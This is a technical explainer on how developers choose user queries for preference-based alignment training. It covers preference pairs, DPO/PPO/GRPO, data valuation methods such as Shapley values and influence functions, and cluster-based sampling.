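# Selecting user queries for alignment training: how to judge what a query is worth

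## How user queries become preference data

In alignment training, developers adjust a language model that already produces fluent text so that its answers suit the people who use it. Before this stage, the model only continues whatever text it receives. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, an open model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produces the right name and then continues with text about state governors, gambling law and plant breeders' rights, whereas a model with alignment training answers in two sentences and stops.

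In much of alignment training, developers take a query (the user's input to the model, which most papers call a prompt), obtain several responses, have a person or another model mark which is better, and train on the result. Queries are plentiful, but responses, labels and computing time cost money, so a developer with millions of queries and a budget for a few hundred thousand has to choose among them. Ideally, developers would choose queries by their value, which is roughly how including a query changes the trained model. Nobody can observe that change in advance, so researchers instead rank queries by how well they cover the range of topics, how good or varied the responses are, how difficult the queries are, or how informative a label would be. These criteria often produce different rankings.

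### From a chat log to a preference pair

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a polite email to a landlord who has kept a deposit. The message is saved in a log. A developer with permission to use the log removes personal details, discards near-duplicates, and keeps this request.

The next step is to collect responses. For *Tulu 3* (2024), its open model family, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) draws four models at random from a pool and takes one email from each. For some queries, one of the responses comes from the policy, the model in training. GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, then rates each email from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. If the four emails average 4.5, 4.0, 3.25 and 2.0, the top email becomes the chosen response and one of the others becomes the rejected response. The query and these two responses form a preference pair.

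Other developers carry out these steps differently. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what five large companies have published about their alignment data, describes an older method. For InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine responses per query. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each query gave 6 to 36 comparisons, minus any ties. The pipeline in the *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) accepts a response as chosen only if it scores at least 8, and if a query yields more than four pairs, it keeps four at random. For part of the data behind *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 used no judge. It took the chosen response from a large model (Qwen3 32B) and the rejected one from a very small model in the same family (Qwen3 0.6B), assuming that the large model's answer is usually better. The same query about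 the deposit could therefore yield thirty-six pairs, one pair, or none if no email scores high enough.

*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) formalizes this process. A query x comes from a distribution μ, two responses come independently from a policy π(·|x), and a label comes from a preference distribution p\*, the probability that the intended user prefers one response to the other. Query selection changes μ and leaves π and p\* unchanged, so its effect depends on which models answer and who labels the responses.

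### Turning comparisons into scores

Two people who read the same two emails may disagree about which is better, so developers treat a label as a draw from a probability. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns each response a score r and sets

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5. A gap of 1 gives about 0.73, so roughly one reader in four would still pick the lower-scoring email, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. A reward model is a network that learns to produce such scores from labelled pairs. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the pairs. The trained model can then score responses that no person has read.

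The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a query changes no probability, so the scores have no natural zero. In *Rufus-Air*, an open training recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran one reward model over several public datasets. Chosen responses averaged 17.06 in Arena Human Preference and −4.23 in HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic. They warn against ranking the datasets by these averages because the zero point is arbitrary. Ranking queries by the raw scores of their responses has the same problem.

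### Three ways to train on a query

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on stored pairs and needs no separate reward model. Write y⁺ for the chosen response, y⁻ for the rejected one, π for the policy and π₀ for a frozen copy of it from before training. The loss on one pair is

L = −log σ( β · log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − β · log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ).

The loss falls as the policy raises the probability of the chosen response, relative to its starting value, by more than that of the rejected one. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with β times the log-ratio in place of the score. The smaller the constant β, the further the policy must move to produce a given difference in score. At the start both log-ratios are zero, so every pair has the same loss, log 2 or about 0.69, whatever the query. If β = 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen email by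 5 and lowered that of the rejected one by 5, the difference inside σ is 1 and the loss is about 0.31. The factor that scales the pair's gradient has dropped from 0.5 to 0.27, so a pair that the policy already gets right moves it less.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the method used in the early commercial systems, trains the policy on fresh responses instead of stored pairs. The policy writes a response to the query, a reward model scores it, and a second network estimates the expected score. Training makes the response more probable if its score is above the estimate and less probable if it is below. PPO clips each change so that no step is too large, and developers usually add a penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point.

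Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does not use the second network. The policy generates a group of responses to the same query, and each response's advantage, the amount by which training should favour it, is its score minus the group's average. If two of eight answers to a mathematics problem are correct and a correct answer scores 1, each correct answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The original version also divides by the group's standard deviation, but *Olmo 3* omits this step because it inflates the weight of questions that are far too easy or far too hard. If all eight answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the query contributes nothing to the update, even though generating the responses used compute.

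With DPO, the developer collects a query's responses and labels once and can reuse them, while PPO and GRPO require new responses each time the query enters a batch.

### How developers test the result

Most experiments on query selection report results on one or more of three benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 queries, on which a GPT-4 judge compares the trained model's response with one from GPT-4 Turbo. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the advantage that long answers have with such judges. Arena-Hard has 500 demanding queries from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare anonymous models, and also reports a win rate against a fixed baseline. Version 2 adds creative writing. WildBench has 1,024 difficult tasks from real chat logs, and its judge model uses a checklist written for each task. All three use a model instead of a person to judge responses. If a model also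 supplied the training labels, part of a gain may reflect tendencies the two models share.

### Where queries come from

Chat logs come closest to showing what users actually ask for. Researchers built WildChat by offering free access to ChatGPT in return for consent to publish the conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 models, collected through Chatbot Arena and a related demonstration site. But users ask for some things much more than others. *Olmo 3* took some of its chat queries from a WildChat release of 4.8 million conversations. During preparation, Ai2 found so much role-play that one fictional character, Natsuki, appeared 1,284 times in an intermediate set of 57,819 samples, so it limited every character to at most ten instances.

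Crowdworkers can write the queries instead. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic asked workers to type whatever they wanted to discuss and to choose between two replies as the conversation went on. Meta also had annotators write their own queries for Llama 2. Chalkidis points out that this leaves no selection step, because the person who compares the responses has just made up the query.

Developers can also generate queries with a model. To train a model to follow instructions exactly, Chang and colleagues started with a hand-written pool of single constraints, such as a length limit or a required word, and had a large model expand them into sets of two to six. They then attached the sets to existing user queries, producing 14,000 new queries, each with Python code to check the answer. Synthetic queries can fill gaps in logs, but they may not resemble anything users would ask.

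### What each step costs

A query from a public log costs almost nothing, but labelling it costs more, even when a model does the labelling. According to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), GPT-4o's ratings for the *Tulu 3* preference data, which began from 271,000 queries, cost about $10,000, or roughly four cents a query. This excludes the computing time for generating the responses.

In reinforcement learning, generating responses takes most of the compute. In Ai2's reasoning runs for *Olmo 3*, the responses the model generated during training, called rollouts, averaged more than 10,000 tokens (word fragments). In one representative run, a training step took 1,000 seconds, of which the weight update took 125. The team estimates that generating text used about five times as much GPU capacity as training for the 32-billion-parameter model, and about fourteen times as much for the 7-billion-parameter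 model.

Selection itself takes compute, because many criteria require model responses. In the reasoning stage of *Rufus-Air*, the policy answers 1,024 queries, sixteen times each, to fill a batch of 256 that meet the difficulty rule. A criterion that used only the query's text would avoid generating those responses, if it were accurate enough.

### How developers say they choose

For InstructGPT (2022), OpenAI took most of its queries from customers using its online Playground. By Chalkidis's account, it removed duplicates by looking for shared opening text, limited the number of queries from any one user, and filtered out personal information and queries longer than 1,000 tokens. About 41,000 customer queries and 10,000 from hired labellers went into the preference data. These selection rules are sensible because they save effort and stop a few heavy users from dominating the set, but they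 don't estimate what a model would learn from a query.

For *Tulu 3*, Ai2 reused queries from the earlier stage of supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and added unused ones from the same sources. *Olmo 3*, published a year later, describes the selection in much more detail. For the general-purpose version, the supervised set has 2.15 million queries and the preference set has about 260,000. To decide which kinds to include, the team began with a baseline of 100,000 queries sampled uniformly from its pool, except that it capped WildChat at 35% of the mix. A footnote suggests that the team set the cap because of what it saw when reading WildChat queries. The team then removed one domain at a time, and in other runs combined 50,000 queries from this baseline with 50,000 from a single domain. Extra coding queries lowered the scores on coding benchmarks. More data did not reliably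 improve results, so the team treated dataset size as another setting to tune.

The team composed nine mixes by hand, using intuition from those runs, and chose one as the final mix. It reports that these mixes beat the near-uniform sample, but with nine attempts against one baseline, the result could partly be luck. The experiments also varied only the mix of domains. Within each domain, queries were selected largely at random, apart from filters for topic and quality.

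For reinforcement learning, developers set rules for single queries, mostly by pass rate, the share of the policy's responses that an automatic checker accepts. The cut-offs vary between teams and even between stages of one recipe. Ai2 sampled eight responses per query and dropped any query with a pass rate above 62.5%. For its 32B model, it started from the set it had already filtered with the 7B model, because it was short of computing power and time. Chang and colleagues drop queries with a pass rate above 80%. In their reasoning stage, they also drop queries that the policy never solves, along with any that a stronger model can't solve, since those may be broken. In their coding stage, they keep queries that the policy failed in four tries, because they think it may solve them later. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) filtered 200,000 candidates down to 53,000.

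Open-ended chat has no automatic checker, so Chang and colleagues settled on a different criterion, which was whether the reward model can score the responses reliably. They tested queries from existing preference datasets, ignoring the stored responses and labels. With HelpSteer3, a dataset with broader and more complex instructions, reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction-following got worse, which the team attributes to unreliable scoring. Unfiltered HH-RLHF queries damaged coding ability. The team chose the 75,815 HH-RLHF queries that remained after filtering out empty or broken examples. After GRPO training on these queries, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard v2 rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard queries and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The comparison is with the model before this stage, so it gives little evidence of how much the choice of queries contributed.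 The team also tracked reward on Arena-Hard v2 queries during training, so the benchmark was not fully held out.

The largest commercial developers mostly don't disclose how they choose their queries. In the documents that Chalkidis surveyed, up to September 2025, OpenAI gives no information on query selection after InstructGPT. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 mentions "striving for coverage of safety policies and use cases", but its Gemma reports don't discuss query selection. Meta refers to classifiers that helped it pick high-quality queries for Llama 4. Alibaba gives more detail about Qwen 2. It tagged instructions by topic and intent and selected for tag diversity, semantic richness, complexity and completeness, though it is unclear whether this applied to the preference data. Chalkidis calls query selection "under-documented", and Chang and colleagues make much the same complaint about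 post-training recipes in general, naming *Tulu 3* as one of the few exceptions.

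## What it means for a query to have value

Developers who cap heavy users or drop queries with a high pass rate are betting that some queries are worth more than others, usually without saying what worth means. A usable definition compares two training runs. Let S be the set of queries a developer already plans to use. Write T(S) for the policy that results when the developer draws responses to every query in S, has them labelled and trains on the labels, and V for some measure of that policy, such as a win rate. The value of a further query x is

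value(x | S) = E[V(T(S ∪ {x}))] − E[V(T(S))].

E averages over sampled responses, labels and training order, which vary by chance from run to run. T fixes the starting model, the source of the responses, the labeller and the training algorithm. Changing any of these choices, or S or V, can change a query's value.

Experiments that hold the pool of queries fixed show some of these dependencies. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on 48,908 preference pairs and measured its win rate against the starting model, so 50 means no change. On the AlpacaEval queries, DPO reached 78.4 and SLiC, a loss that ignores a pair once its margin is large enough, reached 72.1. RS-DPO, which draws new responses from the starting model and scores them with a small reward model, raised the AlpacaEval result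 to 84.8 but lowered the win rate on held-out queries from the training source from 77.6 to 76.0. Whether the new responses helped therefore depended on the measure, though the drop on held-out queries is small.

The value of a query can depend heavily on the labeller, which here is the source of the reward. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) reports results from reinforcement learning on growing sets of queries. When fixed answer-checking rules supplied the reward, the mathematics average fell from 63.1 at 60,000 queries to 51.7 at 100,000. Results kept improving with a learned reward model. The last 40,000 queries therefore had a value of −11.4 points under the rules and a positive value under the reward model, although longer training may account for part of the decline.

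### Two queries that teach the same thing

Suppose query A is the request for a polite email to the landlord, and query B is a request for a courteous letter to a landlord who won't return a deposit. In this invented example, the win rate is 50% with neither query, 53% with either one alone, and 53.5% with both. (No single query would move a real win rate this far.) Each query is worth 3 points alone and 0.5 points once the other is in the set. A developer who computed only the 0.5 for each query might discard both, expecting to lose 1 point, but would lose 3.5.

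The Shapley value, from game theory, averages over these situations. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, proposed it as a way to price training data, for instance to pay patients for their medical records. They set three conditions. An item that never changes performance gets zero. Two items that make the same difference to every subset get the same value. If the performance score is a sum of separate scores, an item's value is the sum of its values for each. Only one formula meets all three, up to a constant C:

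φᵢ = C · Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / (n−1 choose |S|),

where n is the number of items and the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out item i. Here V(S) is short for the performance of a model trained on S. With C = 1/n the values add up to the total gain. For A there are two such subsets, the empty one and {B}, so φ = ½ × (3 + 0.5) = 1.75. B gets the same, and together they account for the full 3.5.

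The exact calculation requires training a model on every subset of the items, or more than a million models for twenty items. Ghorbani and Zou put the items in random order, add them one at a time, record each change in performance, and average over many orders. They stop adding items in each order once performance is close to that of the full set. In three experiments with deliberately mislabelled examples, checking the lowest-valued examples first found the bad labels early. The simpler method of valuing each item by removing it alone did little better than random inspection in two of the three.

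*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) describes Data Shapley as increasingly a standard tool for evaluating data quality. But dividing credit fairly differs from choosing a subset. We can extend the example with a query C, which is on an unrelated topic and always adds 1.5.

| Query | Value alone | Value given the other two | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.5 | 1.75 |
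| B | 3 | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| C | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A developer with room for one query does best with A or B, which gives a win rate of 53. A developer with room for two does best with C and either A or B, which gives 54.5. The Shapley value ranks A and B highest, so a developer who uses it to pick two queries gets 53.5. Ranking each query by its value given the other two puts C first, so a developer who uses that ranking to pick one query gets 51.5. No fixed score that treats A and B alike leads to the best choice in both cases. The developer has to recalculate after each choice, because once A is chosen, B adds 0.5 and C adds 1.5.

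### Queries, pairs, labels and costs

A query has no fixed responses, so its value is an average over the responses and labels it might receive. In a preference pair both are fixed, so the pair's value can be quite different from the query's. The pairs in Zhang and colleagues' experiments come from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 queries with four responses each, scored by GPT-4. Each pair's rejected response is a random pick from the three that did not score highest. If a pair is harmful, the same query with another rejected response might still have helped.

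A label has a separate value, which depends partly on how often the labeller is right. Before labelling, the developer has a query and two responses, which DPO can't use until one response is marked as better. Suppose training on the pair would add 0.2 points if the right response is marked and subtract 0.3 points if the wrong one is. If the labeller is right 80% of the time, the label is worth 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.1 points on average, and at 60% its average value falls to zero.

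A developer should maximize the value gained per unit of whichever resource is scarce. Suppose one query adds 0.02 points with responses of 500 tokens, another adds 0.03 points with responses of 10,000 tokens, and each needs one label. A developer paying experts for labels should prefer the second query, while one short of computing time should prefer the first, which adds about thirteen times as much per token. Claims that a method uses less data often don't specify which resource is saved. Zhang and colleagues' selection method, described below, drops over a third of the pairs, but only after all of them have been labelled, so it reduces training time but not labelling costs.

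### Measuring value after training

The direct way to measure a query's value is leave-one-out retraining, which *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) traces to work by Cook in 1977. For each item, this method compares a model trained on all the data with one trained on everything except that item. For 48,908 pairs, this takes 48,909 training runs.

Even with that budget, noise would hide the effect of a single query. A win rate near 50% on the 805 AlpacaEval queries has a standard error of about 1.8 points, far more than one query is likely to contribute. Results also vary between repeated training runs. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes high variance as a known feature of reinforcement learning and reports three runs of one recipe to estimate the spread.

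Influence functions estimate the leave-one-out effect from a single trained model. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the training items cancel. Give one item d a little extra weight ε, and the minimum shifts by −ε · H⁻¹∇ℓ(θ; d), where θ is the model's parameters, ℓ(θ; d) is the loss on d, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the training loss curves in each direction. To see what this shift does to held-out data, multiply it by the gradient of the validation loss L_val. The validation loss falls by ε times

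IF(d) = ∇L_val(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ; d).

A positive score means that more of d would help. The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, that H is invertible, and that the effect of an item grows in proportion to its weight. The measure must also have a gradient, so the score predicts a loss on validation pairs, and a developer who cares about win rate has to assume that the two move together. Redundancy is a problem here too. A and B will each tend to get a low score because the model has already learned from both.

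For a model with a billion parameters, the Hessian H has 10¹⁸ entries. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, kept the Hessian but restricted it to the roughly 1.2 million add-on weights they trained. Without forming H, they solved (H + λI)x = g iteratively for each of 100 validation pairs, where g is the gradient on that pair and the small constant λ keeps the problem solvable. They trained a reward model on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries. Removing the 10% of pairs with the worst scores and retraining raised accuracy by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant on 1,000 test pairs.

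Gradient similarity simplifies the influence score by replacing H with the identity matrix, which reduces the formula to a dot product of two gradients. The two methods agreed strongly on which pairs were worst, but hardly more than chance on which were best. Removing the 30% of pairs that gradient similarity ranked best reduced the reward model to random guessing, while removing the 30% that the full influence score ranked best left it at about 56% accuracy. So gradient similarity, which takes less compute, seems to find helpful pairs well, at least on this one small dataset.

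### Influence scores for preference pairs

Zhang and colleagues use the version that takes less compute. A pair scores high if its DPO gradient points the same way as the average gradient over the validation pairs. The gradient shrinks as the policy gets a pair right, so pairs the policy has already learned score close to zero.

They first tested whether pairs with high scores make good training data. They trained two small models, Qwen3-0.6B-Base and Llama-3.2-1B, on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs for five epochs (passes through the data). After each epoch, they scored the 5,000 training pairs against 3,000 validation pairs, split the training pairs into thirds by score, and continued training on each third separately.

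Training on the low-scoring third raised the loss on 300 test pairs and pushed the average margin between chosen and rejected responses below zero. With the middle third, the loss fell steadily and the margin grew. With the top third, the loss fell and then rose, while the average margin kept growing. Zhang and colleagues interpret this last result as overfitting, in which a few pairs get very large margins while the margins of many others shrink. They therefore propose the truncated influence function, which keeps the pairs with middling scores and drops those with high or low scores.

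They attribute the poor result for the top third to noise in the validation labels, which makes the validation gradient an imperfect guide. Another possible explanation is that an influence score is accurate only near the parameters at which it was computed, and long training on the top third moves the model away from them. The result is hard to reconcile with that of Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, who found that removing the top-ranked pairs was very damaging. The experiments differ, though, because training only on the top pairs is not the reverse of training without them.

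Scoring the 5,000 pairs took about ten hours on one H100 GPU with the Llama model, so Zhang and colleagues looked for cheaper substitutes that need no gradients. LossDiff is the loss on a pair under the current policy minus the loss under a copy trained further on the validation pairs. If that copy is one small gradient step away, with step size η, then a first-order expansion gives

ℓ(θ; d) − ℓ(θ_val; d) ≈ η · ∇ℓ(θ; d)ᵀ ∇L_val(θ),

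which is the cheap influence score times η. In practice the copy trains for a whole stage, so the link is looser, but the correlation with influence on the Qwen model was still 0.77. The other substitute, IRM (implicit reward margin), is the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss, which measures how far the policy already favours the chosen response relative to its starting point. Its link to influence is mainly an observed correlation, 0.67 on the Llama model early in training and 0.06 by the fifth epoch.

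The combined rule, LossDiff-IRM, keeps a pair only if both scores fall in the middle of their ranges. The team tuned the percentage cut-offs. The developer trains the policy briefly, scores every pair, drops the extremes and retrains on the rest. Computing both scores for the 5,000 pairs took five minutes, not counting the time to train the two copies of the model.

Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on five models, with DPO and SLiC, on four sets of queries. They report that training on 50 to 64% of the pairs gave an average relative improvement in win rate of 13.58% over training on all the data. For Llama-3.1-8B with DPO, the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 78.41 to 87.08, a gain of 8.67 points, or 11.1%. Averaged over all forty comparisons in their main results, the gain is about 8.9 points. The text also gives an average improvement of 15.14% for Qwen3-8B-Base with DPO, but the table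 gives about 11.2%. These win rates are measured against each model's own starting point, so a gain of 8.9 points doesn't mean that the new model would beat the full-data model by that margin.

The gain is still fairly convincing. It appears in all forty comparisons, and random subsets of the same size scored much lower. Adding the 12,227 validation pairs to the training data instead of using them for selection gave no consistent benefit, so the gain did not come simply from having extra pairs. For Pythia-410M, the smallest of the five models, pairs chosen by the exact truncated score gave similar results to pairs chosen by LossDiff-IRM. But on Qwen3-8B-Base, RS-DPO scored higher than the rule on AlpacaEval, 74.1 to 71.5.

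The team also trained models on only the pairs that the rule had dropped. For Llama-3.1-8B with DPO, again on AlpacaEval, the figures are:

| Training data | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| Dropped pairs only | 61.15 |
| Selected pairs only | 87.08 |
| All pairs | 78.41 |

Training on the dropped pairs alone raises the score by 11.15 points, but adding them to the selected pairs lowers it by 8.67. As in the hypothetical landlord example, the value of the pairs depends on what else is in the set, but here it also changes sign. A developer should therefore train on the dropped pairs only if the better ones aren't available.

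### Scoring a query by its reward trajectory

Reinforcement learning offers another source of evidence, because the policy answers the same queries again in every epoch. Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *LIMR*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with PPO on 8,523 mathematics problems and recorded the reward for each problem over time. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong but well-formatted one −0.5, and a badly formatted one −1. They then compared each problem's curve with the average curve. If rᵢᵏ is the reward on problem i in epoch k and r̄ᵏ is the average over all problems, the score is

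sᵢ = 1 − Σₖ (rᵢᵏ − r̄ᵏ)² / Σₖ (1 − r̄ᵏ)².

If the average rewards in three epochs are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, a problem with rewards of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8 scores 0.97. A problem that the policy always solves scores 0, and one that it always answers incorrectly but in the right format scores about −2. The team kept the 1,389 problems that scored above 0.6 and trained the original model again on those alone.

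| Training queries | Number | Average accuracy on three mathematics tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40.5 |
| Random subset | 1,389 | 49.4 |
| Selected by trajectory | 1,389 | 58.1 |
| Full set | 8,523 | 57.0 |

The lead over the full set is only seven problems out of 500 on one test and about three attempts out of 160 on another, and the third test is a tie. The 8.7-point lead over a random subset is much harder to explain by chance, although it comes from one model and, as far as the results show, one run per condition.

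The score measures how closely a query's curve resembles the average curve, which isn't an estimate of what would happen without the query. Li and colleagues expect this resemblance to track value mostly because selecting queries this way worked. Two copies of the same problem would tend to get the same score, so the score doesn't detect redundancy. Part of the benefit may come simply from dropping problems that the model always or never solves. The developer must also train on the full set to obtain the curves. For a single model, this takes more compute than it saves, so the method is worthwhile only if the selected queries are useful again, for later runs or other models. That depends on how far a query's value carries over from one model to another.

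### Is quality a property of the data?

Many selection methods score each item separately. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) presents a general framework for selecting the dataset that produces the best model. In it, a utility function assigns a number to each data point, such as the probability that a text comes from Wikipedia. The framework also covers methods that score an item by its similarity to others, so it doesn't require quality to be intrinsic. But using a fixed quality score means assuming that an item is about equally good wherever someone uses it.

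Zhang and colleagues argue against this assumption. Their argument can be laid out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Calling a training item good means that training on it improves the model.
2. How much it improves the model depends on the model, the other data and the training method.
3. In realistic cases this dependence is strong enough to turn a helpful item into a harmful one.
4. So no score computed from the item alone can be right for every model.

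Someone could reject the first premise and use "quality" to mean clear writing and correct labels, but then a developer could no longer use quality to decide what to train on. The second premise follows from the definition of value. Most of the dispute is about the third, an empirical claim.

For the third premise, Zhang and colleagues note that their rule selects different pairs for different models, with more overlap within the Pythia family than across families. This shows that a pair's score depends on the model, but not that its value does. Their more direct evidence comes from training several models on the same 64% of pairs, picked by GPT-4's scores. Compared with training on the full data, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's win rate on the Vicuna-Bench queries from 73.8 to 80.3 and lowered Qwen3-8B-Base's from 62.1 to 52.2. But Vicuna-Bench has only 80 questions, so each figure has a standard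 error of roughly five points. On the much larger AlpacaEval set, the Llama model gained 2.7 points and the Qwen model's win rate did not change. They don't report the decisive test, which would be to train each model on the pairs selected for the other.

Li and colleagues provide a second case. LIMO and s1 are small sets of mathematics problems with worked solutions from stronger models, and both had given good results with 32-billion-parameter models. When the team fine-tuned its 7-billion-parameter model on the 1,000 s1 examples, average accuracy fell from 40.5 to 38.0. Fine-tuning on LIMO raised it to 45.7, well below the 58.1 from reinforcement learning on the selected problems. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also notes this difference in scale. However, the solutions may have caused the weaker results, and the queries themselves might have been fine for the smaller model.

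Other evidence suggests that value carries over quite well from small models to large ones. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of 40 to 760 million parameters from scratch on ten different data distributions. Data that lowered a small model's loss generally lowered the large model's loss too, even when the small model used 175 times less compute. At 370 times less, the match became poor on two of six test sets. These models shared a design and differed mainly in size, and none of the data was preference data. This result and the overlap within the Pythia family suggest that value may carry over better between sizes of one family than between families, but none of these studies tested that for preference data.

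Even if the third premise holds for some pairs, fixed scores can still be useful, because the conclusion rules out only a score that is right for every model. In Zhang and colleagues' own experiments, selecting 64% of the pairs with an external reward model, whose scores don't depend on the policy, raised the AlpacaEval win rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 78.4 to 83.8 and that of Qwen3-8B-Base from 63.9 to 69.4. For each model, this gain was well over half the gain from LossDiff-IRM.

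The value of a nonsense query, like that of any other query, depends on what the developer measures and on the rest of the data. If a user submits random keystrokes, the responses will mostly be variations on a request to clarify, so a labeller has little reason to prefer one of them and the label is close to random. Changing the model, the sampler or the labeller doesn't help much. But if the developer wants a model that asks what the user meant instead of inventing a question to answer, and measures exactly that, the first few nonsense queries could be quite valuable and the thousandth almost worthless. Nonsense queries seem intrinsically bad because their value is low in nearly every setting a developer is likely to face, which is reason enough to remove them with a simple filter.

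## Grouping queries into clusters and sampling from them

A query is worth less when the training set already contains one like it, so a developer would ideally recalculate every query's value after selecting each one. That is impractical for a million queries, so developers can use clustering as a shortcut. They sort similar queries into groups, called clusters, and decide how many to take from each. This works only if the model learns similar things from queries that look alike.

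### From a pool of queries to clusters

The first step is to remove duplicates. Exact copies are easy to find, but queries built from a shared template are harder. *R.I.P* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that around 70,000 queries in a pool of over 250,000 from WildChat began with the same instructions for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. These would have filled about a quarter of a random sample if left in. To remove near-copies, developers measure how much queries overlap in wording or meaning and drop one of any pair whose overlap exceeds a threshold. This can remove queries that need different answers, such as "sort this list from smallest to largest" and "sort this list from largest to smallest", which overlap almost completely. Duplicates also show how often people ask for something, so a developer who cares about demand should record the counts before deleting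 them.

Next, an embedding model converts each query into a vector, a list of perhaps two thousand numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Diversify and Conquer*, embedded each instruction together with its answer. A developer who chooses queries before generating responses can embed only the query.

The usual clustering algorithm is k-means. It starts with k centres, assigns each query to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. This reduces the sum of squared distances between queries and their nearest centres.

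The developer has to choose k, the number of clusters, and can use the silhouette score as a guide. If a is a query's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster, the score is (b − a) / max(a, b). A query with a = 0.2 and b = 0.5 scores 0.6, and a negative score means that the query would fit better in another cluster. Yu, Chen and colleagues trained models on data selected with different values of k and found that the average silhouette score correlated with benchmark results, so a developer could use it to pick k before training. They also found that as k grows, low-quality text dominates a larger share of the clusters. A rule that samples from every cluster will then select some of that text.

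The number and size of clusters vary a lot between papers. *DISCOVER* (Gholami, Chandhok and colleagues, 2026) grouped about 39,000 questions with images into 150 clusters, or about 260 questions per cluster. *Harnessing Diversity for Important Data Selection in Pretraining Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) selected data for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from raw text, and divided about 600 million texts into 10,000 clusters, or about 60,000 texts per cluster.

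### How many queries to take from each cluster

Suppose a pool of 100,000 queries falls into four clusters, and the developer can afford 1,000 labels. Three common rules give quite different training sets:

| Rule | Coding (70% of queries) | Writing (20%) | Homework (8%) | Medical (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 700 | 200 | 80 | 20 |
| Square-root tempering | 490 | 262 | 166 | 83 |
| Equal | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |

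All three are cases of tempered sampling, which gives cluster j a share of the budget proportional to pⱼ^α, where pⱼ is its share of the pool. Setting α to 1 gives the proportional rule, 0.5 the square-root rule and 0 the equal rule. (The square-root row adds up to 1,001 because of rounding.) A given medical query is about six times as likely to be picked as a given coding query under the square-root rule, and 35 times as likely under the equal rule. A small cluster can also run out of queries. If the pool had only 5,000 queries, only 100 would be medical, and the other 150 labels that the equal rule assigns to that cluster would have to go elsewhere.

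A simple model suggests when each exponent makes sense. Suppose the trained model's error on a cluster is proportional to n^(−b), where n is the number of training queries from that cluster, and that the clusters are equally hard and training on one doesn't affect the others. The developer wants to minimize the average error over all traffic, Σ pⱼ nⱼ^(−b), within the budget. At the best allocation, one more query reduces this sum equally in every cluster, so pⱼ nⱼ^(−b−1) is the same for all clusters and nⱼ is proportional to pⱼ^(1/(1+b)). If doubling the queries halves the error, then b = 1 and the square-root rule is optimal. If the error falls much more slowly, b is close to 0 and the best allocation is close to proportional. The equal rule is the limit for very large b, where a handful of queries removes most of the error. Real clusters differ in difficulty and affect one another, so the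 model gives at best a starting value for α.

The model also helps separate three ideas that people tend to confuse when they talk about "diversity". Coverage means that every kind of request appears in the set, frequency is how often users make a request, and importance is how much depends on the answer. The proportional rule follows frequency, while the equal rule favours coverage. Neither accounts for importance, so the developer has to supply it. If a bad medical answer matters ten times as much as any other bad answer, the medical cluster's weight in the sum rises from 2 to 20, and the square-root allocation becomes roughly 415, 222, 140 and 222. Frequency also needs to be interpreted with care, since a log records what the users of one website asked for.

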